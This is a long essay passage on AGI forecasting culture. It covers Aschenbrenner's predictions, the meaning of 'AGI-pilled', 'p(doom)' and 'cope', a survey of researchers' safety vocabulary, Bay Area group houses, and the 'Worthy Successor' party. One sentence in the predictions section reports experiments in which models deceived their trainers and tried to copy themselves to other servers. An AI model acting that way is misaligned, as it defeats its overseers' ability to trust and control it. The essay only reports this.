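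The argument would be better if it named the missing fact. A lab that says "You would agree if you had seen our internal test results" can test that claim by publishing the results. METR's report on Anthropic came fairly close to such a test. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast a great deal, but Erdil's median was still 2040 in an episode released three weeks later, so missing information explained only some of the disagreement.

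Aschenbrenner's main precedent is Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and could not persuade others to take it seriously. Szilard was right, and a small group can see something everyone else has missed. But Aschenbrenner also notes that Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr played down the possibility of a bomb even after the discovery of fission in 1938. They were among the best-informed physicists alive, so their mistake must have come from how they weighed the evidence, not from a lack of awareness. Szilard is also famous because the bomb worked, and people tend to forget the small groups that were equally certain and wrong.

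The claim also flatters anyone who accepts it. A reader who agrees joins a group that Aschenbrenner compares to Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. Near the end he addresses the reader as a member, writing that the people trying to hold things together are "you and your buddies and their buddies". A flattering claim can be true, but people are less inclined to check it.

These objections apply to his account of who understands AI but not to his forecast, which events can prove wrong. He said the forecast could fail if the labs run out of data, the gains from unhobbling are small, or the long trends break.

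### How the predictions fared

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares the essay with events up to May 21, 2026, and finds that most of the technical predictions it examines had come true or were on course. Aschenbrenner expected models to master GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best score when he wrote was about 60%, and by May 2026 a Gemini model had reached 94.3%. He also expected electricity to limit the American build-out more than chips would, and buyers of large gas turbines now face waits of up to six years.

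He was less accurate about revenue. He extrapolated "very naively" from OpenAI's early growth and estimated that a big technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Google had not reached that figure by May.

Aschenbrenner's political predictions did much worse. He expected the US government to take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project, with trillions of dollars in funding and the backing of an alliance of democracies. By May 2026 there was no such project or alliance, and the government had loosened the chip export controls he expected it to tighten. His deadline has not yet passed. It would also be unfair to blame the few hundred for this prediction, since he wrote that the idea surprised most of his San Francisco friends.

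*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* judges that his optimism about alignment has probably aged worst of all. He argued that models often learn "the thing we meant", but in later experiments models deceived their trainers and tried to copy themselves to other servers.

Aschenbrenner's most important prediction, AGI by 2027, is still unresolved, but it looks much less eccentric than it did in 2024. The AI Futures Project now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, and his definition of AGI also depends on automating AI research.

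*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that anyone who read AMD's investor presentations and SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, could have worked out most of his technical predictions. His success therefore doesn't show that a person had to be one of the few hundred to see this coming. It is better evidence for following the trends than for trusting the insiders.

### The fund

Aschenbrenner also put money behind his view. He had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI when Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized his essay, less than three weeks after its publication. The firm, Situational Awareness LP, shares the essay's name, and its website directs visitors to his writing. Fortune put the fund at $1.5 billion in October 2025. In the essay, he told readers wondering about chip stocks that "Those with situational awareness bought much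 lower than you", and added that the market was still nowhere near pricing in what was coming.

Aschenbrenner's fund is good evidence that he is sincere, since he stands to lose money if he is wrong. But he can also profit when other investors adopt his view, whether or not AGI arrives. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that financial analysts, unlike essayists, normally have to disclose such an interest.

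Rising chip stocks are also weak evidence that he is right about AGI. Nvidia gains when companies spend heavily on AI, even if the spending never leads to AGI. Interest rates are a better test of what investors expect. If investors thought AGI would soon make everyone much richer, they would have less reason to save and companies would have more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise.

Aschenbrenner has described a bet on this, which would pay off if real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) rose above 10%. The ten-year real rate was about 2% in mid-2024 and between 2.0% and 2.4% in May 2026. So bond investors either didn't expect AGI soon or didn't expect it to transform the economy. Aschenbrenner could reply that they still lacked situational awareness, but he could have said the same at any rate below 10%.

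### After the autumn of 2026

By late 2026, far more than a few hundred people took the possibility seriously. On October 17 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid and significant change. Clark (2026) published the lecture in *Import AI 477*, under a title in which he said he had told the IMF that "the Singularity has begun". The singularity is the point when technological change becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. Some of his audience may have left unconvinced, but they had heard the argument from someone building the technology.

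The number might still describe the scene's inner circle. A few hundred people attended The Curve that October, and in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) sensed "fear and dread bordering on panic" beneath the friendly surface. But the guests included politicians, journalists and activists as well as lab staff. If seeing what is coming means having access to unreleased models, probably thousands of people qualify, given how many the frontier labs employ. If it means having the power to decide what happens to those models, probably far fewer than a few hundred do.

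Some people in AI still blame disagreement on ignorance, though the figure of a few hundred people no longer holds. Patel's episode with Kokotajlo and Erdil is subtitled with the quotation "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Schmidt has blamed AI's unpopularity on the industry's "terrible job of marketing our benefits". TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* suggests instead that Americans may understand the technology perfectly well and dislike what it is doing.

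## The words "AGI-pilled", "p(doom)" and "cope"

Aschenbrenner argued in 165 pages that most people had not yet understood what was coming, and people in the scene can make much the same point with slang. Someone who has become convinced that AGI is near is "AGI-pilled", a person's estimate of the chance of disaster from AI is their "p(doom)", and a doubt that looks like a comforting excuse is "cope".

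### "AGI-pilled"

The ending "-pilled" comes from the 1999 film *The Matrix*, whose hero takes a red pill and discovers that the world he knew was a simulation. People in online political forums later called themselves "red-pilled" when they thought they had seen through a widespread lie, and the ending then spread to almost any belief or enthusiasm. It is unclear who first attached it to AGI.

In *agi (disambiguation)*, published in early 2025, the San Francisco writer Jasmine Sun says she spent her first two years in the city trying to shut out talk of AGI. Then her friends "started converting" one by one, and she began asking for introductions to the "most AGI-pilled person you know". The request sounds half joking, but it was also practical, since her friends would know whom she meant.

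People who say "AGI-pilled" describe a change of mind as waking up, which makes it hard to describe a change back. Someone might expect AGI within three years, study the question further and conclude that it will take 20. Calling them "blue-pilled" would mean that they were deluded, and "un-pilled" sounds like a loss of faith. "Update", which also appears in Sun's essay, is more useful, because rationalists use it for changing a probability in either direction in response to evidence. Sun wrote that she wouldn't call herself a believer yet, but had "updated" toward thinking that AI really matters. The AI Futures Project uses the word in the titles of its forecasts.

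"AGI-pilled" also leaves out what a person expects and when. Sun reviewed about 75 years of attempts to define AGI and concluded that the term works better as a "shibboleth", a word that marks who belongs to a group, than as a technical milestone. In her account, the AGI-pilled all believe that machines will soon be more cognitively capable than people, but milestones matter less to them than "a feeling of existential weight". If so, two AGI-pilled people may agree on less than they think. Sun's evidence is mostly reading and conversations with friends, so her account may fit her circle better than the labs.

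Critics of the belief in AGI also use the word "AGI-pilled". MIT Technology Review used "How Silicon Valley got AGI-pilled" as a section heading in its essay comparing the belief to a conspiracy theory.

### "p(doom)"

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The earliest known use is in a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, left on LessWrong in May 2009. The suspicion that people gain from quoting a high number is nearly as old as the term. The next year, Tyler warned LessWrong readers against getting their p(doom) from an organization that wanted their money so it could save the world, meaning the group now called MIRI. Other users voted the comment down.

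The term reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. By then people in the scene were asking one another for their numbers as routinely as other people ask about jobs. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this a "ritual exchange" and points out that people often make forecasts as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. A number works well as small talk because it is quick to say and invites one in return. It can also test newcomers. Someone who answers "about 15%" seems to have thought about the subject. "15% of what?" is the better question, but someone who asks it may seem not to know the term.

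Asking for a number brings out information that people might not volunteer. Some safety researchers are cheerful, and a listener could mistake this for optimism until one of them gives a figure of 70%. Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their p(doom) on his podcast *Doom Debates*, concedes that the answer may provide only about one bit of useful information, which is whether the guest falls between 10% and 90% or is confident one way or the other, but he thinks this bit explains a lot. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball on the show, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, and Shapira thought their disagreement about policy followed from that difference.

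### The figures from autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at the company, who wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years.

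Most of the others who spoke up gave no number. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) includes a post by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who didn't know his probability of literal extinction but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. Wolfe may have been as worried as Hubinger, but his answer had no number to put in a headline. Within two days Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views and Coxon's had 24.1 million. Hubinger may also have drawn readers because he is senior and was still at the company, but much of the criticism that followed was about the 10%.

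The table gives figures that current and former insiders announced that season, along with older ones that journalists repeated.

| Who | Figure | Event, as reported | Deadline, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | About September 2036 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | 10–20% in August; 10% "not unreasonable" in September | Human extinction | None |
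| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50% | Doom, if superintelligence exists | None |
| Scott Aaronson, formerly OpenAI | 5–50% | Doom | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (older figure) | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI (older figure) | About 20%, or 10–30% | Doom | None |

Musk has two entries because two articles published a week apart gave different figures for him. In late November, Agence Science-Presse's *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* (2026) listed 0.1%, 10% and 100% among the numbers heard in recent months.

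### Why the same number can mean different things

Only one row of the table has both a clear event and a deadline. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The choice of definition can change the number a lot, even for one person. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave two estimates that could each be called his p(doom). He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of extinction from building it at about 20%.

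Deadlines matter just as much. If the risk is spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk by 2100 is about 0.14% a year. Writers also quickly lose track of deadlines. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated the claim as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, apparently confusing it with Coxon's "end of the decade". VandeHei and Allen opened their article by warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which fits Coxon's post but not Hubinger's.

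A third difference is whether the number assumes that advanced AI will exist. Irving's 50% does. To turn such a figure into an overall risk, a forecaster multiplies it by the chance that someone builds superintelligence. Take two people who each put the risk of doom by 2036 at 10%:

- One thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by then, and a 50% chance that it would be fatal (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1).
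- The other is certain that superintelligence will arrive by then, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would be fatal (1 × 0.1 = 0.1).

Two people can give the same p(doom) while disagreeing about when superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be. One might doubt that it is near but think it would be extremely dangerous, while the other expects it soon and is fairly confident about safety.

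People's p(doom) estimates may not be independent of one another. In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after considering other people's opinions. Deferring to others in this way is reasonable, but anyone who averages his 10–20% with his colleagues' estimates counts those colleagues' opinions twice.

Critics object that all the numbers are guesses, however carefully people define them. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Wright (2026) makes the same charge in the title *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. Hinton largely agrees. He told CNN in August that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Weather forecasters can compare their past forecasts with the weather, but nobody can do this for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave no one to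 make the comparison.

A guess can still be useful if people know what it is a guess about. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) specifies that he means only extinction caused by AI. He then calculates that if mathematicians could reduce its probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, since more than eight billion people are alive. This calculation needs a numerical probability rather than a phrase like "quite worried". But the result depends on a guess, because nobody can measure whether a research program lowers the risk by 0.1% or by a thousandth of that.

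Harford describes a more careful approach, a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. In it, AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of several sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of small disasters, and the results may reveal something about the large ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These figures refer to a specific event and two dates, so readers can at least tell what Hubinger and the forecasters disagree about.

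### "Cope"

In the online slang of the 2010s, "cope" became a noun for a comforting story that people tell themselves to avoid an unpleasant fact. The joke word "copium", from "cope" and "opium", names an imaginary drug for people who can't accept a loss. In arguments about AI, a believer might apply "cope" to the claim that a model only predicts the next word, or to a lawyer's remark that clients will always want a human. On X, where much of this slang spreads, "cope" is often the entire reply.

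Writers can say that skepticism is a comfort without using the word "cope". In December 2024 Casey Newton, a technology journalist who sorts AI opinion into two camps, titled an essay *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Unlike a one-word reply, an essay has room to argue that the skeptics are wrong as well as comfortable.

C. S. Lewis called this move "Bulverism" in the 1940s. A person assumes that an opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining why they made the mistake. The explanation may be correct. A translator has an obvious reason to hope that machines will never translate well, and most forecasters have underestimated recent progress. But a comforting belief can be true, and the belief that AGI is near can also be comforting, for example to someone who dislikes their career and may be relieved to hear that careers are ending.

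The accusation is also hard to answer. If the translator denies being motivated by fear, the denial can look like more cope. Pointing to a sentence that a model mistranslated is a better answer, but anyone already convinced that the translator is coping can dismiss that too. The only sure way to end the conversation is to agree or leave, and people who watch this happen may decide not to voice their own doubts.

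Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can also attract ridicule. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson describes how some "rationalist AI doomers" mocked him on Twitter, years later, for a podcast he recorded in 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. He had said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI but was radically uncertain how long it would take, which was a defensible view at the time. One quarrel on Twitter is weak evidence, but it suggests that in these circles, expecting AGI too late can damage a person's reputation more than expecting it too early.

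### "Hype", "cult" and "doomer"

Skeptics have their own labels, and they also use some of these to explain why people hold a view instead of arguing against it. Calling a forecast "hype" attributes it to financial motives. VandeHei and Allen report the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them over smaller rivals. They counter that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations. Coxon, who had just quit, wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Drake Thomas, who was still at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked in reply whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the company went public.

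That exchange is about whether the staff were sincere, not whether they were right. "Hype" is a fairer charge than "cope" in one respect, because outsiders can sometimes check who owns shares and who gains from a regulation.

Critics can also apply labels so broadly that no answer would satisfy them. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* contrasts AI "boosters" with existential "fearmongering" and argues that both help sustain a vision of AI with supreme capabilities. These categories leave no neutral name for someone who has concluded from the evidence that AI will soon be very powerful, though they may fairly describe how the two groups affect the public.

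"Cult" is the harshest of the labels. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, a post tied to his graduate seminar on forecasting, says he has lived for over a decade among a "millenarian death cult". Millenarians expect the present world to end soon. Recht also compares AI forecasts with the computer models that predicted ecological collapse in the 1970s, and says that charts and simulations make prophecies look objective when they aren't. Believers can do little with the label except take offense, but they could answer the comparison by showing where the AI forecasts use better data.

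*Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* contains one reply to the religious comparison. Metz is a New York Times reporter who had written about AI as a "techno-religion", and the reply to him is that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books fit that description much better than Yudkowsky's writing does, yet didn't catch on in the same way. If people in the scene were mainly looking for a religion, Kurzweil was the more obvious choice. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why Yudkowsky's writing caught on as it did, though this doesn't show that his arguments were better.

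"Doomer" originally meant someone fatalistic about problems such as climate change or oil running out. In AI it covers anyone very worried about catastrophe, including people who spend their free time trying to prevent one. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported from a picnic for such people, halfway between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that the label is usually "not a compliment". The organizer, Dony Christie, preferred to think of himself as a night watchman. The label is a poor guide to when someone expects AGI, since Aschenbrenner dismissed the "doomers" while expecting it by 2027 himself.

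### Do experts share a vocabulary?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether AI professionals know the more technical terms that safety researchers use. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

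Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. More people knew the "alignment problem" (47%), but a third did not really know it. Safety researchers knew less than other respondents about some machine-learning terms.

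People who knew the safety vocabulary tended to worry more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the link was often weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

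Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the causation could also run the other way. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship program and would be expected both to know the terms and to worry. All nine of Field's averages for this group are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably describe just seven people. Only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

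In an experiment that bears on his explanation, Field gave each respondent one of four short readings, including an extract from Aschenbrenner's essay and a news article that didn't mention AGI. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the arguments might have had more effect if ignorance were the main cause of skepticism.

People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents to the survey were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A believer who judged the respondents by their vocabulary would take many of them for skeptics.

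### Which of the words save time

Every technical field has jargon, mostly because specialists get tired of repeating long phrases. Surgeons and sailors also sound like members of a club, but that is no reason to think they are wrong about surgery or sailing. "Instrumental convergence" is good jargon because it replaces a sentence with two words, and a skeptic can use the term to argue that it won't happen.

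"P(doom)" can pass the same test, since believers and skeptics both use it and it is much shorter than "the probability that AI will cause human extinction". But it saves time only when the speaker and listener have the same event and deadline in mind. Saying "above 10% for extinction by 2036" takes a few seconds longer but prevents most of the confusion.

"AGI-pilled" is adequate for describing a person, but not a view. Sun's friends understood her request, and a longer phrase would have served her no better. As a description of a view, "she expects AGI by 2029" is about as short and more specific. It is also easier to revise, because the pill metaphor implies that anyone who changes her mind has stopped seeing the truth.

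"Cope" is a poor rebuttal because it doesn't explain what is wrong with the argument.

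## Group houses and parties

Many people who work on AI in San Francisco and Berkeley live with others who do, and see them again at parties. A housemate's disapproval is harder to ignore than a stranger replying "cope" on X, and what people say about AGI can also affect whether their housemates' friends offer them jobs or invest in their startups.

### AGI House

The scene's best-known group house is a rented mansion in Hillsborough, a wealthy suburb on the peninsula. It opened in 2022 as NeoGenesis and later became AGI House. Founders live and work there, and outsiders come for talks and hackathons, where teams race to build software in a day or a weekend.

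Jeremy Nixon, a former Google researcher, and Rocky Yu are fighting in federal court over the name AGI House. Nixon says he renamed the house and that Yu, its hired manager, then stole the brand (Bloomberg Law, *‘AGI House’ AI Event Trademark Fight Expands With Countersuit*, 2025). Yu says Nixon abandoned the project and wanted to come back after seeing it succeed (Daily Journal, *Entrepreneur says manager stole AI mansion, denying he abandoned it*, 2025).

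By May 2024 there was a separate AGI House, founded by Nixon, in San Francisco's Twin Peaks neighborhood. Forbes' *The Techbro Turf War Over AI's Most Hardcore Hacker House* (2024) reported that Nixon and Yu had both applied for the trademark and were willing to go to court. Yu sued first, and Nixon filed his own suit on December 17, 2025. They also disagree about who started the original house. Deep Tech Week's speaker profile *Jeremy Nixon* credits Nixon and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. AGI House's website traces the house to Yu and three friends, who were planning an investment fund and imagined inviting ambitious people to live together and build AGI.

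Both men evidently think the name is worth a lot, though the lawsuits aren't about whether AGI is near. Forbes found that the Hillsborough house was trying to raise $35 million for a fund that would invest in its residents and in people who came to its events. The people who choose the guests could then also choose whom to finance. A founder who thought AGI was 30 years away might still get the money, since many AI products make sense whether or not AGI is near, but might not mention that view at dinner.

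AGI House's promotional site presents Josh Payne as an example of how much a resident can gain. He thought of his startup, Coframe, during a dinner discussion at the house. He built the first prototype at one of its hackathons, recruited his technical team at its events and later raised $9 million from outside investors. The site is an advertisement, and it doesn't include the number of residents who left with nothing. Still, Payne would probably have found it much harder to get an idea, a team and a reputation if he had lived alone.

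Discussions at AGI House are often more modest about AI than its name suggests. More than 100 people came to a 2026 event there about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. AGI House's newsletter introduced the event by calculating that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 1,000-step task only 0.004% of the time. The calculation (0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times) assumes that a single error ruins the task, but a good agent can notice a mistake and fix it. Still, a newsletter meant only to spread excitement about AGI would not have chosen this figure. An issue from autumn 2025 also said that agents were "less advanced than headlines imply", based on AGI House's own experience with them.

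The house also introduces founders to people who know more than they do. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, visited with a team from Google DeepMind in 2026. A resident who expected AGI sooner after that evening might have been swayed by Brin's fame or by something they learned from the visitors.

Sixty people attended a hackathon on open-source AGI at Nixon's house in San Francisco. In the posted invitation, AGI House asked them to build something "that you feel is AGI relevant". Almost any AI project would fit that description, so having AGI in an event's name is weak evidence that the guests expect it soon.

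### Who gets a room

Group houses were common in the Bay Area long before the AI boom. *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* (Ruiz and You) draws on 2024 interviews with more than a dozen residents and leaders, and describes a shared spreadsheet that tracked 50 houses. High rents and a supply of large Victorian homes make sharing sensible, whatever the residents believe about AI. One network, Haight St. Commons, includes a house for people raising foster children together and another for people who have been in prison. *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* also quotes Jason Benn, who runs a nonprofit that supports group living, as saying that his project "is not about building AI hacker houses".

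Even the houses for founders didn't start out focused on AGI. Genesis House, which has 21 bedrooms and was reportedly the biggest hacker house in Cerebral Valley (Fortune, 2023), started in March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. HF0 is a three-month residency for founders in a former archbishop's mansion. By 2024 it mostly housed people working on AI, but a few years earlier many of its residents were building cryptocurrency projects. These founders' interest in AI may be sincere, but they seem to have come to San Francisco to start companies rather than to build AGI.

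Ruiz and You describe houses where an applicant sublets a room for up to a few months before the residents vote on whether the applicant can stay. Ruiz and You don't mention any house that asks for opinions about AI. But residents will tend to vote for people they enjoy talking to at dinner, so in a house full of AI founders the vote probably helps select people who are excited about AI.

The founders of these houses also believe that meeting someone new carries little risk and could change your life. "You never know which kid is going to make both of you millionaires," Benn said of investors and young founders. Someone who believes this has a good reason to go to every party and avoid annoying anybody there.

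Rationalists and effective altruists have group houses of their own, and some raise and homeschool their children together. Someone who falls out with their housemates may lose their home, their circle of friends and their children's school. Most people stop living this way as they get older. Thomas Schulz, who founded a campus for AI founders in San Francisco, had lost interest in large group houses by 27. But AI researchers are young. Pariser guessed that the lab staff and researchers at The Curve, held at Lighthaven in October 2026, had a median age of around 30.

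### What people in Berkeley would not say

In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley tried to find out which opinions people there found hard to voice. The visitor held fewer than ten formal interviews and about 30 casual conversations, mostly with people involved in AI alignment. The visitor then wrote 23 short vignettes based on what around ten of them said, naming the characters mostly after Shakespeare's. Some of the characters must therefore be based on the same person.

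One of them, Valentine, meets an established professional named Rosaline by chance and makes a good impression, and she invites him to a party at an office after working hours. He hadn't known such parties existed. Several prominent alignment researchers are there, and what they tell him may help his own research. The experience reminds him of a computer game in which talking to the right character unlocks the next part of the story, and he wonders whether he should talk to people like Rosaline more often.

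Nobody at the party asks Valentine what he thinks about AGI, and he leaves better informed. But he also learns that people hear useful research news through invitations, and that invitations depend on being liked. Another character, Brutus, is sensitive about parties he isn't invited to because the guests are both his friends and his competitors for jobs and funding. Hamlet came to Berkeley to find mentors, and he avoids asking stupid questions because he fears they would dismiss him.

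The vignettes about work are more specific. Thurio used to work at an AI organization and thought the management was terrible, but he tells people only that the leadership could have been better. He doubts that he could find equally useful work outside effective altruism, and doesn't want to alienate people in such a small field. Taurus was skeptical when Google supplied Anthropic with computing power, but he didn't tell his friends at Anthropic, partly because they might doubt that he was on their side and partly because he might apply for a job there. Brabantio says nothing about AI policy because any opinion would seem to align him with a set of other opinions, some of which he doesn't hold.

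Months later, before publishing, the visitor asked the participants whether they still agreed with what they had said. The table counts their answers.

| Subject | Vignettes | Withdrawn | Weakened | Unchanged | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship at work | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-censorship among friends | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Everything else, including status and attitudes to doom | 12 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

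People backed away most from what they had said about work. Brabantio's vignette is one of the two withdrawn, and Thurio's and Taurus's are among those weakened, although Taurus stood by his for more distant acquaintances. They may have exaggerated at first, or they may have since found secure jobs and could speak more freely. With so few participants, one or two people could account for the whole pattern.

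Most people stood by their accounts of self-censorship among friends or felt more strongly about them than before. Othello, who felt more strongly, has a friend at an AI lab and suspects that the friend's work could turn out to be anything from insignificant to the end of civilization. He doesn't press the matter, because telling a friend "I think you're destroying the world" would be unbearably awkward.

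The sample is small, and the visitor didn't choose it at random. The visitor included some of the vignettes because they were surprising, and filled gaps with guesses, relying on the participants to correct them. Some participants checked the drafts much more closely than others.

None of the 23 vignettes is about when AGI will arrive. Three are about the possibility of doom, and the people in them are struggling to face it or are relieved to have found others who take it seriously. The subjects people avoided were mostly effective altruism, their employers and one another's research. Any effect on timelines can therefore only be inferred from how people treated other awkward subjects.

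The inference is still reasonable. Charles, for example, avoids conversations about social justice. He thinks a clumsy remark would most likely have no consequences, but that he has little to gain by speaking and something to lose. Someone who privately expected AGI in 2060 could reason the same way at a party where a grantmaker was listening. They could do so even if the grantmaker liked disagreement, as long as they weren't sure of that.

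People risk more by questioning the scene's beliefs when their friends and work are part of it. Most of Fang's friends and colleagues are effective altruists, and he finds it hard to ask whether the movement does harm. If he concluded that his calling lay elsewhere, he would have to start over, and he fears that his friends would keep only superficial contact with him. He knows that this distorts his thinking, and he has been trying to make friends outside the movement. A skeptic with a tenured job and old friends outside the scene would risk much less by speaking up.

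The overlap between the circles is hard to measure. One reader of the vignettes, who had lived in Berkeley for up to about six weeks at a time, estimated that at almost every social event more than a quarter of the guests worked in the reader's office, and that at any moment more than a quarter were talking about AI or effective altruism. The reader hadn't found this while doing similar work in Boston, Oxford and Washington. These are guesses by someone who came to Berkeley for work and so naturally met colleagues.

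People in Berkeley also reward some kinds of disagreement. Cato, another character, complains that rationalists tear down half-formed ideas before they can develop. Someone with a careful argument for long timelines might find an eager audience there, but would do worse with only a vague feeling that everyone was getting carried away. A vague feeling that AGI is near could be easier to share, because nobody has to defend what everyone else already assumes.

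People in different parts of the scene face opposite pressures on how worried to sound about AI's dangers. Jasmine Sun, the San Francisco writer, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a June 2026 interview that the more accelerationist people in Silicon Valley had turned "doomer" almost into a slur. She thinks this matters mainly because it influences what young people choose to work on. A newcomer might try to sound more worried at a Berkeley group house and less worried at a founders' party in San Francisco, but could say at either that they expect AGI within five years without surprising anyone.

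### The "Worthy Successor" party

In June 2025 about 100 people gathered in a $30 million San Francisco mansion to discuss what should come after humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, organized the event, called "Worthy Successor", on the premise that AI might become so morally and intellectually superior to people that it should decide the future of life. Wired first reported the event, and *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) and *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity* (Tangermann) both rely on its report.

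One speaker, the writer Ginevera Davis, argued that it may be futile to build human values into AI, and proposed "cosmic alignment", in which AI would pursue values that people don't yet understand. But if people can't understand those values, they can't tell whether an AI has discovered them or gone wrong. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned against creating AI without understanding consciousness, because people might build something they could neither control nor trust. Faggella closed by arguing that a successor would have to be conscious and able to keep developing by itself.

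Faggella told Wired that he ran "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", and his party wasn't a celebration of the race to AGI. He said people at the big labs know that AGI will probably end humanity but don't discuss it because "the incentives don't permit it". If he is right, a private party might be one of the few places where lab staff can say what they think. Even so, his guests took it for granted that AGI would come.

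It is less clear who the guests were. Tangermann's headline calls them top AI researchers, and Today's General Counsel places them at major AI labs, but neither article names a guest from a frontier lab. The most impressive description comes from a LinkedIn post by Faggella, who hosted the party and may have had a reason to talk up the guest list. He described founders whose companies were worth up to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI".

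Faggella has acknowledged that his audience is unusual. At a later symposium in New York in September 2025, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", as Vox reported in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*.

Sun has heard similar views in private. A man at a conference workshop told her he worried less about what AGI would do to humans than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge afterwards. These views trouble her because some influential people hold them, but she doesn't think they are common inside the labs.

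Tangermann mocked the guests for treating AGI as a given, arguing that language models still failed at the most basic tasks. Todd found that models then improved faster than most forecasters had expected. Their failures in June 2025 were therefore a poor guide to their later abilities. The guests may have been wrong to want a successor to humanity, but that doesn't affect how soon one could exist.

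### A picnic and a gala

On a Sunday in October 2026, a couple of dozen people met for a picnic in a park on San Francisco Bay to discuss recent calls to slow AI down. Dony Christie organized the picnic in a spot between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Marketplace that he hoped people from the labs could "just meet at a park in between them and work out a deal".

The guests came from AI startups, big technology companies, nonprofits and activist groups, but Marketplace quotes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, called safety an engineering problem and thought better cybersecurity would help a lot. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, told her he strongly disagreed and wanted advanced AI development to stop completely. A third guest wanted regulators to treat AI companies like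 people who manage dangerous animals.

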